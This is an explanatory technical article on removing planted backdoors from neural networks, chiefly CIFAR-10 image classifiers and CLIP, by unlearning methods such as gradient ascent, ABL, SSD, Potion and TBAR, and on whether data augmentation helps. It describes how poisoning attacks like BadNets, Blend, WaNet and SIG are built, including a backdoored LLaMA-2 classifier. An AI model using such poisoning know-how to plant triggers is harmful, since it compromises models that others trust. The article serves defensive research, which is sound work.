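# Removing backdoors from neural networks by combining data augmentation with unlearning

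## Backdoors, unlearning and augmentation explained

A backdoor in a neural network is a behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the network gives an output the attacker chose in advance, called the target label; otherwise it works normally. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a road-sign recogniser that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, backdoored a face recognition system so that it identified people wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person chosen by the attacker.

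Few people make a neural network entirely by themselves. They download datasets and trained models, or pay someone else to do the training, which gives attackers a chance to insert a backdoor. A user who suspects a backdoor can train a new network on trusted data, if there is enough of it, or try to repair the existing one. One way to repair it is unlearning, in which the defender changes the trained network so that it loses the unwanted response. Data augmentation means training on altered copies of inputs, and it may help by breaking the link between the trigger and the target label.

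### How poisoning plants a backdoor

One example will serve throughout. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels each, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They fall into ten classes numbered 0 to 9, and class 0 is aeroplanes. The attack goes like this:

1. The attacker picks 10% of the training images, 5,000 in all, from the nine classes other than aeroplanes.
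2. In each of them the attacker turns the 3×3 block of pixels in the bottom right corner white.
3. The attacker changes the label of each altered image to 0.
4. Someone, perhaps the victim, trains a network in the usual way on the 45,000 untouched images and the 5,000 altered ones.

Some notation. The clean set $D_c$ holds the untouched pairs $(x, y)$ of image and true label. The trigger function $T$ turns an image into its triggered version. For the white patch,

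$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $p$ is a white image, the mask $m$ is 1 on the nine corner pixels and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The demonstration code in *BackdoorBox* (2023), a software library of attacks and defences, builds exactly this patch. With $y^*$ for the target label (here 0) and $P$ for the images the attacker picked, the poisoned set is

$$D_p = \{(T(x_i),\, y^*) : i \in P\}.$$

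Training then looks for the network parameters $\theta$ that make the total loss small:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x), y) \;+ \sum_{(x',y^*)\in D_p} \mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'), y^*).$$

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives less probability to the recorded label. Nothing in the formula marks the second sum as malicious. The poisoned samples show frogs, trucks and cats, all labelled "aeroplane", and the images share only the white patch. Learning the patch is by far the easiest way to reduce the second sum. In a backdoored digit classifier, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger. Their road-sign network had groups of neurons that fired only when the trigger was present.

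Ordinary testing does not catch a backdoor, because the test images carry no trigger. In the digit experiments, the backdoored networks' error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on clean data, and sometimes below it. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, ran an attack very close to the running example, with a white corner block, 10% poisoning and target label 0, on a mid-sized image network called PreAct-ResNet18. The backdoored network classified 91.32% of clean test images correctly and assigned 95.03% of triggered ones to class 0. The same architecture trained on clean data reaches 93.65% accuracy, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *BackdoorBench*, a large benchmark of attacks and defences. The poisoning therefore lowered accuracy by about two points, which a user would hardly notice without a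 clean network for comparison.

A poisoning rate of 10% is high. Chen and colleagues needed only around 50 poisoned samples, in a training set of about 600,000, to exceed a 90% attack success rate. Results at 10% may also overstate how well some defences work at lower rates. Wu and colleagues tested several defences based on fine-tuning (further training of the finished network on a little clean data). As the poisoning rate increased, the attack success rate left after the defence first rose and then fell sharply. They suggest that at moderate rates the network already fits the clean images almost perfectly, so more training on them barely changes its weights.

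### Kinds of trigger

The corner patch is called BadNets, after the paper. It is visible, fixed in one place and identical on every image, which makes it about the easiest trigger to defend against.

Blend, from Chen and colleagues, lays a faint second picture $\tau$ over the whole image: $T(x) = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\tau$ for some small $\alpha$. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that no pixel changes by more than $\alpha$ if pixel values are between 0 and 1.

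*WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the image very slightly along a fixed, smooth field of displacements, without adding anything to it. People asked to tell triggered images from clean ones were wrong on 28% of images with WaNet and 7.4% with patches. The attacker also trains on images with other, random warps and their true labels, so that only the chosen warp sets off the backdoor. This requires control over the training itself as well as the data.

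With input-aware triggers, the attacker computes a different pattern for each image, so the defender has no single pattern to find.

SIG overlays faint sinusoidal stripes. It is a clean-label attack, meaning the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged, so someone checking the labels by eye would find nothing wrong. The other attacks above are usually dirty-label. The size of the target class limits how many images a clean-label attacker can poison. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training aeroplanes, so a 10% poisoning rate means striping every one of them. Wei and colleagues did this, and their SIG network reached only 84.48% clean accuracy before any defence, probably because it was never trained on an aeroplane without stripes. A repair can then *raise* clean accuracy, as several did in their experiments.

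In text classifiers, the trigger is a rare word, a sentence structure or a writing style. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) gives the example of the film review "A cinematic disaster", which a sentiment classifier correctly marks as negative until someone adds the meaningless token "cf" at the end. A syntactic trigger is harder to spot because the attacker rewrites the sentence in a chosen grammatical form, and every word may be ordinary.

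### What unlearning and augmentation change

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses a chosen behaviour or the influence of chosen data, without retraining from scratch. Most work on machine unlearning is about removing the influence of data. For example, when a person withdraws their records, the model should end up as if it had never seen them. *InstantForget* (2026) separates this from backdoor unlearning, which should remove the link from trigger to target label while preserving ordinary accuracy, including accuracy on the target class. In the running example, the defender doesn't need to remove all influence of the 5,000 images of frogs, trucks and cats. The backdoor is gone if the network classifies a patched frog as a frog, even if those images still affect the network in other ways.

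The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent. It raises the loss on a forget set, usually the suspected poisoned samples, whereas ordinary training would lower it. This makes the network less likely to classify images with the patch as "aeroplane". Defenders normally keep training on clean images at the same time to preserve the rest of what the network has learned. A known weakness is trigger shifting, where the patch starts pushing images towards another wrong class.

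Data augmentation predates backdoor attacks and unlearning, and has mostly been unrelated to security. Practitioners flip, crop or recolour training images so that a network does not depend on incidental details such as framing. Every augmentation includes a rule for labelling the result. A flipped image keeps its label, and a mix of two images usually gets their labels mixed in the same proportion.

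How an altered image is labelled matters more here than how it is altered. Stamping a white patch on an image of a frog is poisoning if the image is labelled "aeroplane", but augmentation if it is labelled "frog", which teaches the network to ignore the patch.

### Measuring the backdoor and the damage

Nearly every experiment measures clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. ASR is the share of test inputs from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target label when the trigger is added.

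This calculation uses invented results for the running example. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 of them aeroplanes. If the network classifies 9,150 of the clean images correctly, its clean accuracy is 9,150 / 10,000 = 91.5%. The evaluator then stamps the patch on the 9,000 images that are not aeroplanes. If the network classifies 8,550 of them as aeroplanes, the ASR is 8,550 / 9,000 = 95%.

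The ASR excludes aeroplanes because a network with no backdoor would correctly assign most patched aeroplanes to class 0, and counting them would give it an ASR of about 10%. Even without them, a clean network's ASR would be slightly above zero. If the network is 92% accurate and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will assign a little under 1% of the other images to class 0. A repaired network with an ASR of 1% may therefore have no measurable backdoor left.

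Unlike triggered accuracy, ASR does not measure whether triggered images that avoid the attacker's target class are classified correctly. It also covers only the trigger the evaluator tested, and Abad and colleagues show that other patterns can activate the same backdoor.

### What the defender holds

Methods that look like rivals often assume quite different things about what the defender has to work with.

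The most generous assumption is that the defender has all 50,000 training images but doesn't know which 5,000 are poisoned. The defender can then search for the poisoned ones. Anti-backdoor learning (ABL), as Wu and colleagues summarise it, relies on networks fitting poisoned samples faster than clean ones. It flags suspect samples by their loss early in training and then unlearns them. Another method, D-BR, looks for samples that are unusually sensitive to image transformations. A defender with the training data can also control how the network is trained, including the augmentation.

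Sometimes a detector or an investigation has already identified some of the poisoned samples, say 500 of the 5,000. The defender can use these as the forget set for gradient ascent, which requires little else besides some clean images.

A defender who knows the trigger can stamp it on any clean image to get a triggered copy with a known true label. Running a few of these copies through the network also reveals the target label. Chapagain and colleagues work in this setting and allow the trigger to be one that the defender has reconstructed. One of the methods in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) also assumes a known trigger. It puts the real trigger on 10% of the clean tuning images, keeps their true labels and fine-tunes for 20 epochs (passes through the data). Knowing the trigger is a strong assumption, since attackers do not publish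 their triggers.

The defender very often has only the suspect network and a small set of clean data. Wei and colleagues allow 5% of the training data (2,500 images) and neither the trigger nor the target label. That is too little data to train a good replacement network. The defender can instead fine-tune the suspect network on the clean images, with or without augmentation, or search for a substitute for the unknown trigger. Neural Cleanse, an early method of the second kind, looks for the smallest patch that makes the network assign images to each class, and treats a class with an abnormally small patch as the likely target.

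A defender can derive some of these resources from others. Identified samples reveal a BadNets trigger, because the same white square is visible in all 500 patched images. An input-aware trigger puts a different pattern on each of the 500 images, so they reveal little about the next pattern. A defender who has the trigger and some clean images can combine them to make a forget set. Clean images alone contain neither the trigger nor poisoned samples, so a method that has only clean images must get any information about the trigger from the network.

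### The question

Unlearning combined with augmentation removes a backdoor more precisely than unlearning alone if it reduces the attack success rate (ASR) more for the same loss of clean accuracy, loses less clean accuracy for the same fall in ASR, or does better on both. The comparison is fair only if both methods are tested on the same network, against the same attack, and with the same data and information available to the defender. If only the combined method is given the trigger, a better result may be due more to the trigger than to augmentation.

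Two comparisons from Wei and colleagues illustrate the definition, though neither involves augmentation. Against SIG, fine-pruning (which removes suspect neurons and then fine-tunes) left an ASR of 26.20% and a clean accuracy of 89.10%. Neural attention distillation (NAD), which trains the network to imitate a copy fine-tuned on clean images, left 10.66% and 90.02%. NAD is better on both measures, so it is more precise. Against the BadNets patch, NAD reached an ASR of 2.14% with 89.87% accuracy, while another pruning method, ANP, reached 4.88% with 90.88%. Here NAD removed more of the backdoor but did more damage to clean accuracy, so neither method counts as more precise. Most methods have an adjustable setting, such as the learning rate or the number of epochs, so the best way to settle such cases is to tune both methods to the same clean accuracy and then compare ASR, though published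 tables seldom allow this.

A defender can apply augmentation before or during unlearning. In the first case, the defender augments the data while the network is first learning from the poisoned data, in the hope that the backdoor takes hold only weakly or that the poisoned samples become easier to pick out for the forget set. Only a defender who controls the training can do this. This option has also been little explored. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defence, count augmenting the training data as a pre-training defence. They found that pre-training defences and those spanning several stages were rare, while nearly 60% of defences act only after training.

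Augmenting during unlearning means using the altered copies to repair the network. One example is stamping the known trigger on correctly labelled images. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) is another example. It uses augmented clean images to repair a network that someone else has already trained. A defender without access to the original training data can use this method if they have some clean images to alter.

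## Unlearning without augmentation

Judging whether augmentation helps requires knowing how well unlearning works without it. In some experiments, gradient ascent removes a backdoor almost completely and lowers clean accuracy by only one or two percentage points. In others, it barely changes the network or ruins it. Much of the later research is about achieving the first result reliably.

### One step of gradient ascent

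The defender starts with a backdoored network, some clean images $D_c$ and a forget set $F$ of triggered images that still carry the attacker's label $y^*$. Chapagain and colleagues write the objective, which training then makes as small as possible, as

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x),y)}_{\text{clean images}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{(x',y^*)\in F}\mathrm{CE}(f_\theta(x'),y^*)}_{\text{forget set}}.$$

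Because of the minus sign, $L$ gets smaller when the loss on the forget set gets larger.

Here is one update in the running example, with a single image from each set:

1. The network classifies a clean frog labelled "frog" and a patched frog labelled "aeroplane". Suppose it gives the right answer 95% probability on the clean image, and "aeroplane" 90% on the patched one. The losses are $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ and $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$.
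2. For each loss, the defender computes the gradient, which is the direction in weight space that raises that loss fastest. Call the gradients $g_c$ (clean) and $g_F$ (forget).
3. The weights move a small distance $\eta$ down one gradient and up the other: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g_c + \eta\, g_F$.

The network now assigns a slightly higher probability to "frog" for the clean image and a slightly lower probability to "aeroplane" for the patched one. The defender repeats this step over many batches.

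Cross-entropy has no upper limit, because $-\ln p$ grows without bound as $p$ approaches zero. The objective therefore has no minimum. More training can always lower it by making the network more wrong about the forget set, long after the backdoor is gone and even if accuracy on clean images starts to fall.

Ascent also starts slowly on a strong backdoor and speeds up as the backdoor weakens, whereas ordinary training slows down near its goal. The gradient with respect to the network's score for "aeroplane" has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to "aeroplane". This size is 0.0001 when $p$ is 99.99% and 0.9 when $p$ is 10%. The slow start and later acceleration are probably part of the reason ascent tends to change the network too little and then too much.

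### Why the trigger can shift

Trigger shifting follows from the same gradient. The network computes a raw score $z_k$, called a logit, for every class $k$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax formula $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The loss on a triggered image is then

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\ln p_{y^*} = -z_{y^*} + \ln\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and differentiating gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_{y^*}} = p_{y^*}-1, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_k} = p_k \quad (k\neq y^*).$$

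Ascent moves each logit in the direction of the loss's derivative with respect to it. With step size $s$, the target logit falls by $s(1-p_{y^*})$, and every other logit rises by $s\,p_k$, in proportion to its class's current probability. These updates don't depend on which class is correct. For the true class $c$ and a wrong class $w$ other than the target, the gap $z_w - z_c$ changes by $s(p_w - p_c)$, so the gap widens in favor of whichever class already has the higher probability.

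Take a patched frog and only three classes. The network gives "aeroplane" 0.90, "truck" 0.07 and "frog" 0.03. With $s = 1$, the first step lowers the aeroplane logit by 0.10 and raises the truck and frog logits by 0.07 and 0.03. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps | Aeroplane (target) | Truck (wrong) | Frog (true) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.070 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.885 | 0.082 | 0.034 |
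| 4 | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.051 |
| 7 | 0.511 | 0.400 | 0.089 |
| 8 | 0.311 | 0.592 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.930 | 0.045 |

After eight steps the image no longer counts towards the ASR, because the network classifies it as a truck. The probability of "frog" never rises above about 10%, and by the tenth step the network assigns "truck" a higher probability than it originally assigned "aeroplane".

A real update changes weights that all images share, so the logits won't follow this path exactly. A patched frog also still looks like a frog, and the clean term keeps training the network to recognize frogs. If "frog" starts with the second-highest logit, the same arithmetic makes it the top prediction. Shifting is a danger when a wrong class regularly ranks second on triggered images.

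With only two classes, a network that moves away from the wrong label can only move towards the right one. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on PCam, a set of medical scans labelled by whether they show tumour tissue. It used Scrub, a method related to ascent that alternates between pushing the network away from its old answers on the forget set and preserving its behaviour elsewhere. Scrub did well on PCam for this reason, although it did badly on the ten-class CIFAR-10 when only part of the poison had been identified.

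Even with two classes, though, the trigger can start pushing inputs away from the target class. One of the experiments by Chapagain and colleagues shows signs of this. They backdoored the language model LLaMA-2 so that it classified film reviews rewritten in a particular sentence structure as "positive", and then applied negative preference optimization, a gentler variant of ascent. Afterwards the network classified only 5.96% of triggered negative reviews as positive. But it classified only 66.89% of all triggered reviews correctly, against 78.99% for a network retrained on clean data. If about half the reviews are positive, these figures imply that it classified some 60% of the triggered positive reviews as negative. The exact share is uncertain, because results varied a lot between the three runs and the rewriting makes reviews harder for any network to classify. ASR does not measure these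 errors because it leaves out inputs from the target class.

It is less clear how often plain ascent shifts a trigger. Chapagain and colleagues credit the observation that this happens to a 2026 paper by Zhao and colleagues, and they report results only for the strongest competing method in each setting, which was never plain ascent. Their own remedy trains the network to give the same answer with and without the trigger.

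### Knowing when to stop

In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) studied ascent on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with no backdoor. They compared the predictions of 100 unlearned networks with those of 100 networks retrained without the forget set. With most settings of the learning rate and training time, ascent either left the network close to the original or broke it. Adding descent steps on the remaining data helped on one forget set, but forgetting 0.2% of the data this way took about a quarter as much computation as full retraining.

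In some runs, the network appeared to forget ten random images without harm. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because finding those runs required choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the final score. A defender in practice couldn't choose them this way, having no retrained network to compare with.

They also argue that ascent has the wrong goal, but this criticism mostly doesn't apply to backdoors. If the forget set is a random sample of $n$ training images, a network retrained without it should classify those images about as well as it classifies test images. The probability that the two accuracies differ by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. For 500 images and a difference of ten percentage points, that is less than 1 in 10,000. Ascent lowers accuracy on these images, which moves the network away from the retrained one. But a network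 trained without poisoned samples would hardly ever classify a patched frog as an aeroplane, so raising the loss on that label is the right goal.

The lack of a stopping point does carry over. Suppose a clean network would give "aeroplane" a probability of 1% on a patched image of a frog. Its loss on the attacker's label would be $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. Gradient ascent keeps raising the loss past 4.6, and the defender doesn't know that 4.6 was the right value. Instead, defenders usually watch clean accuracy and the predictions on the forget set, and stop when accuracy starts to drop or the predictions have changed.

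### Anti-backdoor learning

Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) builds its own forget set from samples that the network learns unusually fast. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks in turn. The loss on poisoned samples fell faster than the loss on clean ones every time, and for six of the attacks the poisoned loss was almost zero after two epochs.

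Simply picking the samples with the lowest loss works poorly, because plenty of clean images are easy as well. ABL widens the gap first. It trains a network from scratch for 100 epochs:

1. For 20 epochs, it minimises $\mathrm{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot \ell$ for each sample, where $\ell$ is the sample's loss and $\gamma = 0.5$. Above 0.5 this is ordinary training. Below 0.5 the sign flips and the update pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the recorded label, so the clean images hover around that level. The network learns the poisoned samples so quickly that their losses drop through the barrier anyway.
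2. It puts the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, 500 images, into the forget set.
3. For 60 epochs, it trains normally on all the data, including the poison, to recover clean accuracy.
4. For the last 20 epochs, it applies ascent to the forget set at a very low learning rate.

Against BadNets, the barrier in step 1 raised the share of the 500 isolated images that were poisoned from 26% to 100%.

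These are the results on CIFAR-10, in per cent.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 3.04 | 85.43 | 86.11 |
| Blend | 100 | 16.23 | 84.51 | 84.06 |
| Input-aware | 100 | 18.46 | 83.88 | 85.34 |
| SIG | 99.46 | 0.09 | 84.16 | 88.27 |
| Average of ten attacks | 97.73 | 7.69 | 83.55 | 84.76 |

Neural attention distillation, the best of the three rivals, averaged an ASR of 20.40% and a clean accuracy of 80.37%. However, it had less to work with, since it used only a trained network and 5% of the data, known to be clean. ABL did worst against an attack that mixes features of ordinary images, where 29.81% of triggered images were still classified as the target. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is hard to isolate because its faint overlay resembles natural features of photographs.

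The clean accuracy figures flatter ascent. The backdoored networks had no augmentation, because it interferes with the attacks, while ABL used random crops, flips and blanked-out squares throughout step 3. The stated purpose was to improve clean accuracy. So some or all of the gain in the last column may come from augmentation, and ABL isn't a pure example of unlearning without it. (Augmentation can also affect how well suspects separate from clean images, but ABL used none while isolating them.)

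A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues starts from a network that has already been trained. They used Neural Cleanse to reconstruct trigger patterns from 500 clean images, then ran gradient ascent on those patterns. ASR against BadNets fell from 100% to 0.12%, while clean accuracy barely changed, from 85.43% to 85.38%. Removing SIG reduced clean accuracy more, from 84.16% to 80.53%, and left an ASR of 3.21%. Triggered accuracy is not reported for either experiment, so any shifting would have gone unnoticed.

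Li and colleagues isolated 500 of the 5,000 BadNets samples and retrained a network from scratch without them, but ASR stayed at 100%. Shuffling the labels of those 500 samples left it at 99.98%, while gradient ascent on them lowered it to 3.04%.

The objective helps to explain this. If the 500 isolated samples are only deleted, the model still learns the backdoor from the other 4,500. Gradient ascent on the isolated samples counteracts that learning, and its effect is strong because each term of the objective is an average. The 4,500 hidden samples make up only about 9% of the 49,500 images in the "clean" term, while the isolated samples make up all of the other term. If the hidden and isolated samples produce similar gradients, the push away from "aeroplane" is about eleven times as strong as the pull towards it. The results at higher poisoning rates also fit this explanation. With half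 the training set poisoned and still only 1% isolated, ASR fell to 4.98% for BadNets and to about 26% for the input-aware attack. At 70% poisoning, ABL still worked against BadNets, but the input-aware attack kept an ASR of 69.36%.

### When only some poisoned samples are known

After training a network, a company may discover that someone tampered with some of the data. Inspecting a random part of the dataset will turn up a few of the poisoned samples but not the rest. Goel and colleagues call the task of repairing such a network "corrective unlearning". Their backdoor is nearly the same as the one in the running example, but they poisoned only 500 images (1% of the training set). They gave each method between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images.

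Retraining from scratch without the identified images is the gold standard when the aim is privacy, but it did not help remove the backdoor until the defender had found at least 80% of the poisoned images. At 80%, a hundred poisoned images remained among almost 50,000, enough to plant the backdoor again. Fine-tuning on the remaining data failed for the same reason, as did Scrub, whose preservation step keeps relearning the trigger from the undetected poison.

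One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, which is 50 images. It does no further training and edits the weights directly. For each weight $\theta_i$ it estimates an importance, meaning how sensitive the loss is to that weight, once on the forget set ($I_{F,i}$) and once on the training data ($I_{D,i}$). It then shrinks the weights that matter far more to the forget set:

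$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i \cdot \min\!\left(\lambda\,\frac{I_{D,i}}{I_{F,i}},\,1\right) \quad\text{if}\quad I_{F,i} > a\, I_{D,i},$$

where $a$ sets how unusual a weight must be and $\lambda$ how strongly to shrink it. If $\lambda = 1$ and a weight is 800 times as important to the forget set, SSD divides it by 800. Goel and colleagues did find a few such extreme weights in the backdoored network. When the manipulation was a mass of swapped labels between cats and dogs, no ratio exceeded 200, and SSD failed completely. A backdoor seems to sit in a small number of weights, which makes it easier to cut out than a general confusion.

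SSD can tolerate undiscovered poison because it uses the training data only to compute averages, and a few hundred bad images hardly affect an average over 50,000. This tolerance should weaken as the poisoning rate rises. The published CIFAR experiments stop at 2%, below the 10% in the running example.

Averaged over all the fractions of poisoned data identified, SSD lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.94 percentage points, from 90.52%, a loss few users would accept. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and was tested with a larger network, accuracy fell by 3.25 points.

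*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) reduces the damage in two ways. It changes the importance estimate to produce fewer extreme values, so SSD shrinks fewer weights by mistake. It also adds a stopping rule. The method starts with a very cautious threshold $a$ and lowers it step by step until the share of identified poison that the network still assigns to the attacker's label has fallen to 20% of its original value. The rule doesn't aim for zero because some poisoned images may really belong to that class, and a healthy network should still assign them that label.

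Schoepf and colleagues measured how many triggered test images returned to their true class, relative to a network retrained without any poison. A shifted trigger would count as a failure on this measure, which makes it more demanding than ASR. These are averages over CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three poisoning rates up to 2%, and shares of identified poison from 10% to 100%:

| Method | Triggered images healed | Change in clean accuracy |
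|---|---|---|
| No repair | 18.24% | 0 |
| Retraining without the identified poison | 40.68% | +0.04 points |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 points |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 points |

Potion healed more and damaged less than SSD, so it is more precise. It took about 11 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. With a single poisoned image as the forget set, Potion still healed 68.01% on average, though with large variation, while SSD achieved nothing. However, the average in the table includes many easier trials, in which the defender knows most or all of the poison.

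Sometimes the defender has no poisoned training image and has only seen the network make a strange mistake. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one misclassified test image and uses influence functions to estimate how much each training example contributed to the prediction. It then gives the test image a random label, blurs, rotates or recolours it, and computes the influences again. The influence of poisoned training samples falls sharply under nearly every alteration, while that of clean samples shows no clear pattern. The method uses augmentation to find the forget set, and the network never trains on the altered image.

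After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of attack and dataset. The next best detectors did so in three. However, the method also flags many clean images. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, it found 99.1% of the poisoned images, but only 17.6% of the images it flagged were poisoned. With 500 poisoned images, that means it flagged about 2,800 images, of which about 2,300 were clean.

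This reverses the ranking of the unlearning methods. On the sets flagged by Δ-Influence, Li and colleagues found that retraining and fine-tuning on the remaining data worked best, whereas SSD and Scrub removed the poison but lost a lot of clean accuracy. Discarding 2,300 correctly labelled images out of 50,000 does little harm, but raising the loss on them teaches the network mistakes. The choice of method therefore depends on the errors in the forget set. If the set misses much of the poison, retraining fails, but active methods such as ascent and SSD may still work. If it catches nearly all the poison along with many clean images, the active methods reduce clean accuracy.

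The number of poisoned samples found can also be a poor guide to whether removing them will stop the attack. Witches' Brew is a clean-label attack designed to make a model misclassify one particular test image. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned samples, but removing those stopped the attack. Removing the other 80.6% instead left the attack fully effective.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) also tested unlearning against Witches' Brew, with a more pessimistic result. According to Li and colleagues' summary, existing unlearning methods did not remove the attack even when the forget set contained every poisoned sample, and only retraining without all of them worked. This doesn't contradict the successes against BadNets, because removing an attack with no reusable trigger is a different problem from removing one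 triggered by a white patch. But according to *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025), Pawelczyk and colleagues also found gradient ascent and its variants inadequate against backdoors in fairly small networks. Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues got a very different result on a larger network.

### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues worked with CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. It classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class. They further trained pretrained CLIP models on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the image had the trigger and the caption contained the word "banana". For unlearning, they used 1,500 other images with the true trigger.

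One or two epochs of ascent could remove the backdoor with little damage, even for BadCLIP, an attack optimised specifically against this kind of model. With more epochs, clean accuracy often dropped sharply. A clean-data term would probably have slowed the decline, but this version of ascent had none, so the experiment doesn't show how the full objective would have behaved.

Their alternative is Trigger removal by Backdoor Arithmetic (TBAR), and it begins by making the backdoor *stronger*:

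1. Fine-tune the backdoored network, with weights $\theta_b$, on triggered images that carry the attacker's label. Call the new weights $\theta_{b+t}$.
2. Take the difference, $\tau = \theta_{b+t} - \theta_b$. This is a task vector, a record of how the weights move when the network learns one particular thing, in this case the backdoor.
3. Subtract a multiple of it from the original weights: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_b - c\,\tau$. Choose $c$ by trying several values on a small validation set.

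If TBAR fine-tuned for only a single step of plain gradient descent, it would be identical to gradient ascent. Where $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the triggered images, the fine-tuning step gives $\tau = -\eta g$, and subtracting $c\tau$ moves the weights by $+c\eta g$, which is an ascent step. The methods differ over more steps. Ascent recalculates its direction from weights it has already damaged, and its steps keep getting larger. TBAR finds its direction by lowering a loss, a well-behaved process, and then moves the weights along one straight line, so the defender only has to choose the distance, which $c$ sets.

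This can work only if the backdoor and the ordinary skills lie in separate directions in weight space. Abdelraheem and colleagues tested that by splitting the weight changes from training into a trigger part and a remainder, then recombining them in different amounts. Over a wide range of amounts, the trigger part mainly affected the model's behavior on triggered images, and the remainder mainly affected its behavior on clean ones.

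The table below shows results for the larger of two CLIP models when the true trigger was known. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then ASR, in per cent.

| Attack | Backdoored | Gradient ascent | TBAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 74.89 / 99.93 | 74.08 / 0.00 | 74.16 / 0.14 |
| Blend | 74.76 / 99.94 | 73.42 / 0.00 | 74.25 / 0.19 |
| WaNet | 74.76 / 99.80 | 73.17 / 0.02 | 74.08 / 0.19 |
| BadCLIP | 74.83 / 99.97 | 73.20 / 0.02 | 72.67 / 0.14 |

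TBAR kept up to 0.9 points more accuracy than ascent on three attacks, but ascent always left the lower ASR, and against BadCLIP ascent was better on both measures. All the remaining ASRs are so low that the differences hardly matter. Ascent is about as good as TBAR when it stops in time, but stopping late does much less harm with TBAR.

The gap widens when the defender has to guess the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed triggers with DECREE, a tool that searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network encode all images alike. On the smaller CLIP model, which had a clean accuracy of 61.39% before the repair, ascent with the reconstructed Blend trigger left an ASR of 76.40% and a clean accuracy of 56.92%. TBAR left an ASR of 0.90% and a clean accuracy of 55.56%. Against WaNet, the ASRs were 35.67% for ascent and 0.64% for TBAR, and TBAR again lost more accuracy. DECREE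 doesn't detect BadCLIP, so neither method had a reconstructed trigger to use against it.

In smaller-scale tests that trained only the image half of CLIP on a single dataset, the method reduced accuracy somewhat more. On CIFAR-100 with BadNets, ASR fell from 99.96% to 0.02% and accuracy from 88.77% to 85.61%. Results were worse for a convolutional version of CLIP on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs, where accuracy fell from 76.99% to 67.48% and ASR was still 5.11% after unlearning. This result matters for comparisons with other work because most backdoor experiments use convolutional networks.

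A task vector computed from one network can also work on another. Abdelraheem and colleagues computed one from a model backdoored on ImageNet and subtracted it from a model backdoored on SUN397 with the same patch but a different target label. ASR fell from 91.20% to 0.99%, although accuracy dropped from 74.76% to 69.29%. The vector evidently captured something about the patch itself as well as its link to one label. Knowing the trigger matters more here than having a lot of data, since a larger forget set brought no clear benefit and mixing clean images into it made the results worse.

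CleanCLIP, a defence that fine-tunes on 100,000 clean pairs and on augmented copies of their images and captions, reduced the ASR of BadNets on the larger model to 1.38%, with 68.99% accuracy. TBAR kept accuracy about five points higher with 1,500 images. The comparison is useful but one-sided, because only TBAR was given the trigger.

For a large pretrained model and a known trigger, augmentation can improve very little on the two usual measures, because ASR is already below 0.2% and accuracy drops by between about half a percentage point and two points. Augmentation has more room to help on smaller convolutional networks and with reconstructed triggers. It may also have room to improve triggered accuracy, which Abdelraheem and colleagues don't report. Their results show that the network no longer classifies triggered images as bananas, but not whether it classifies them correctly.

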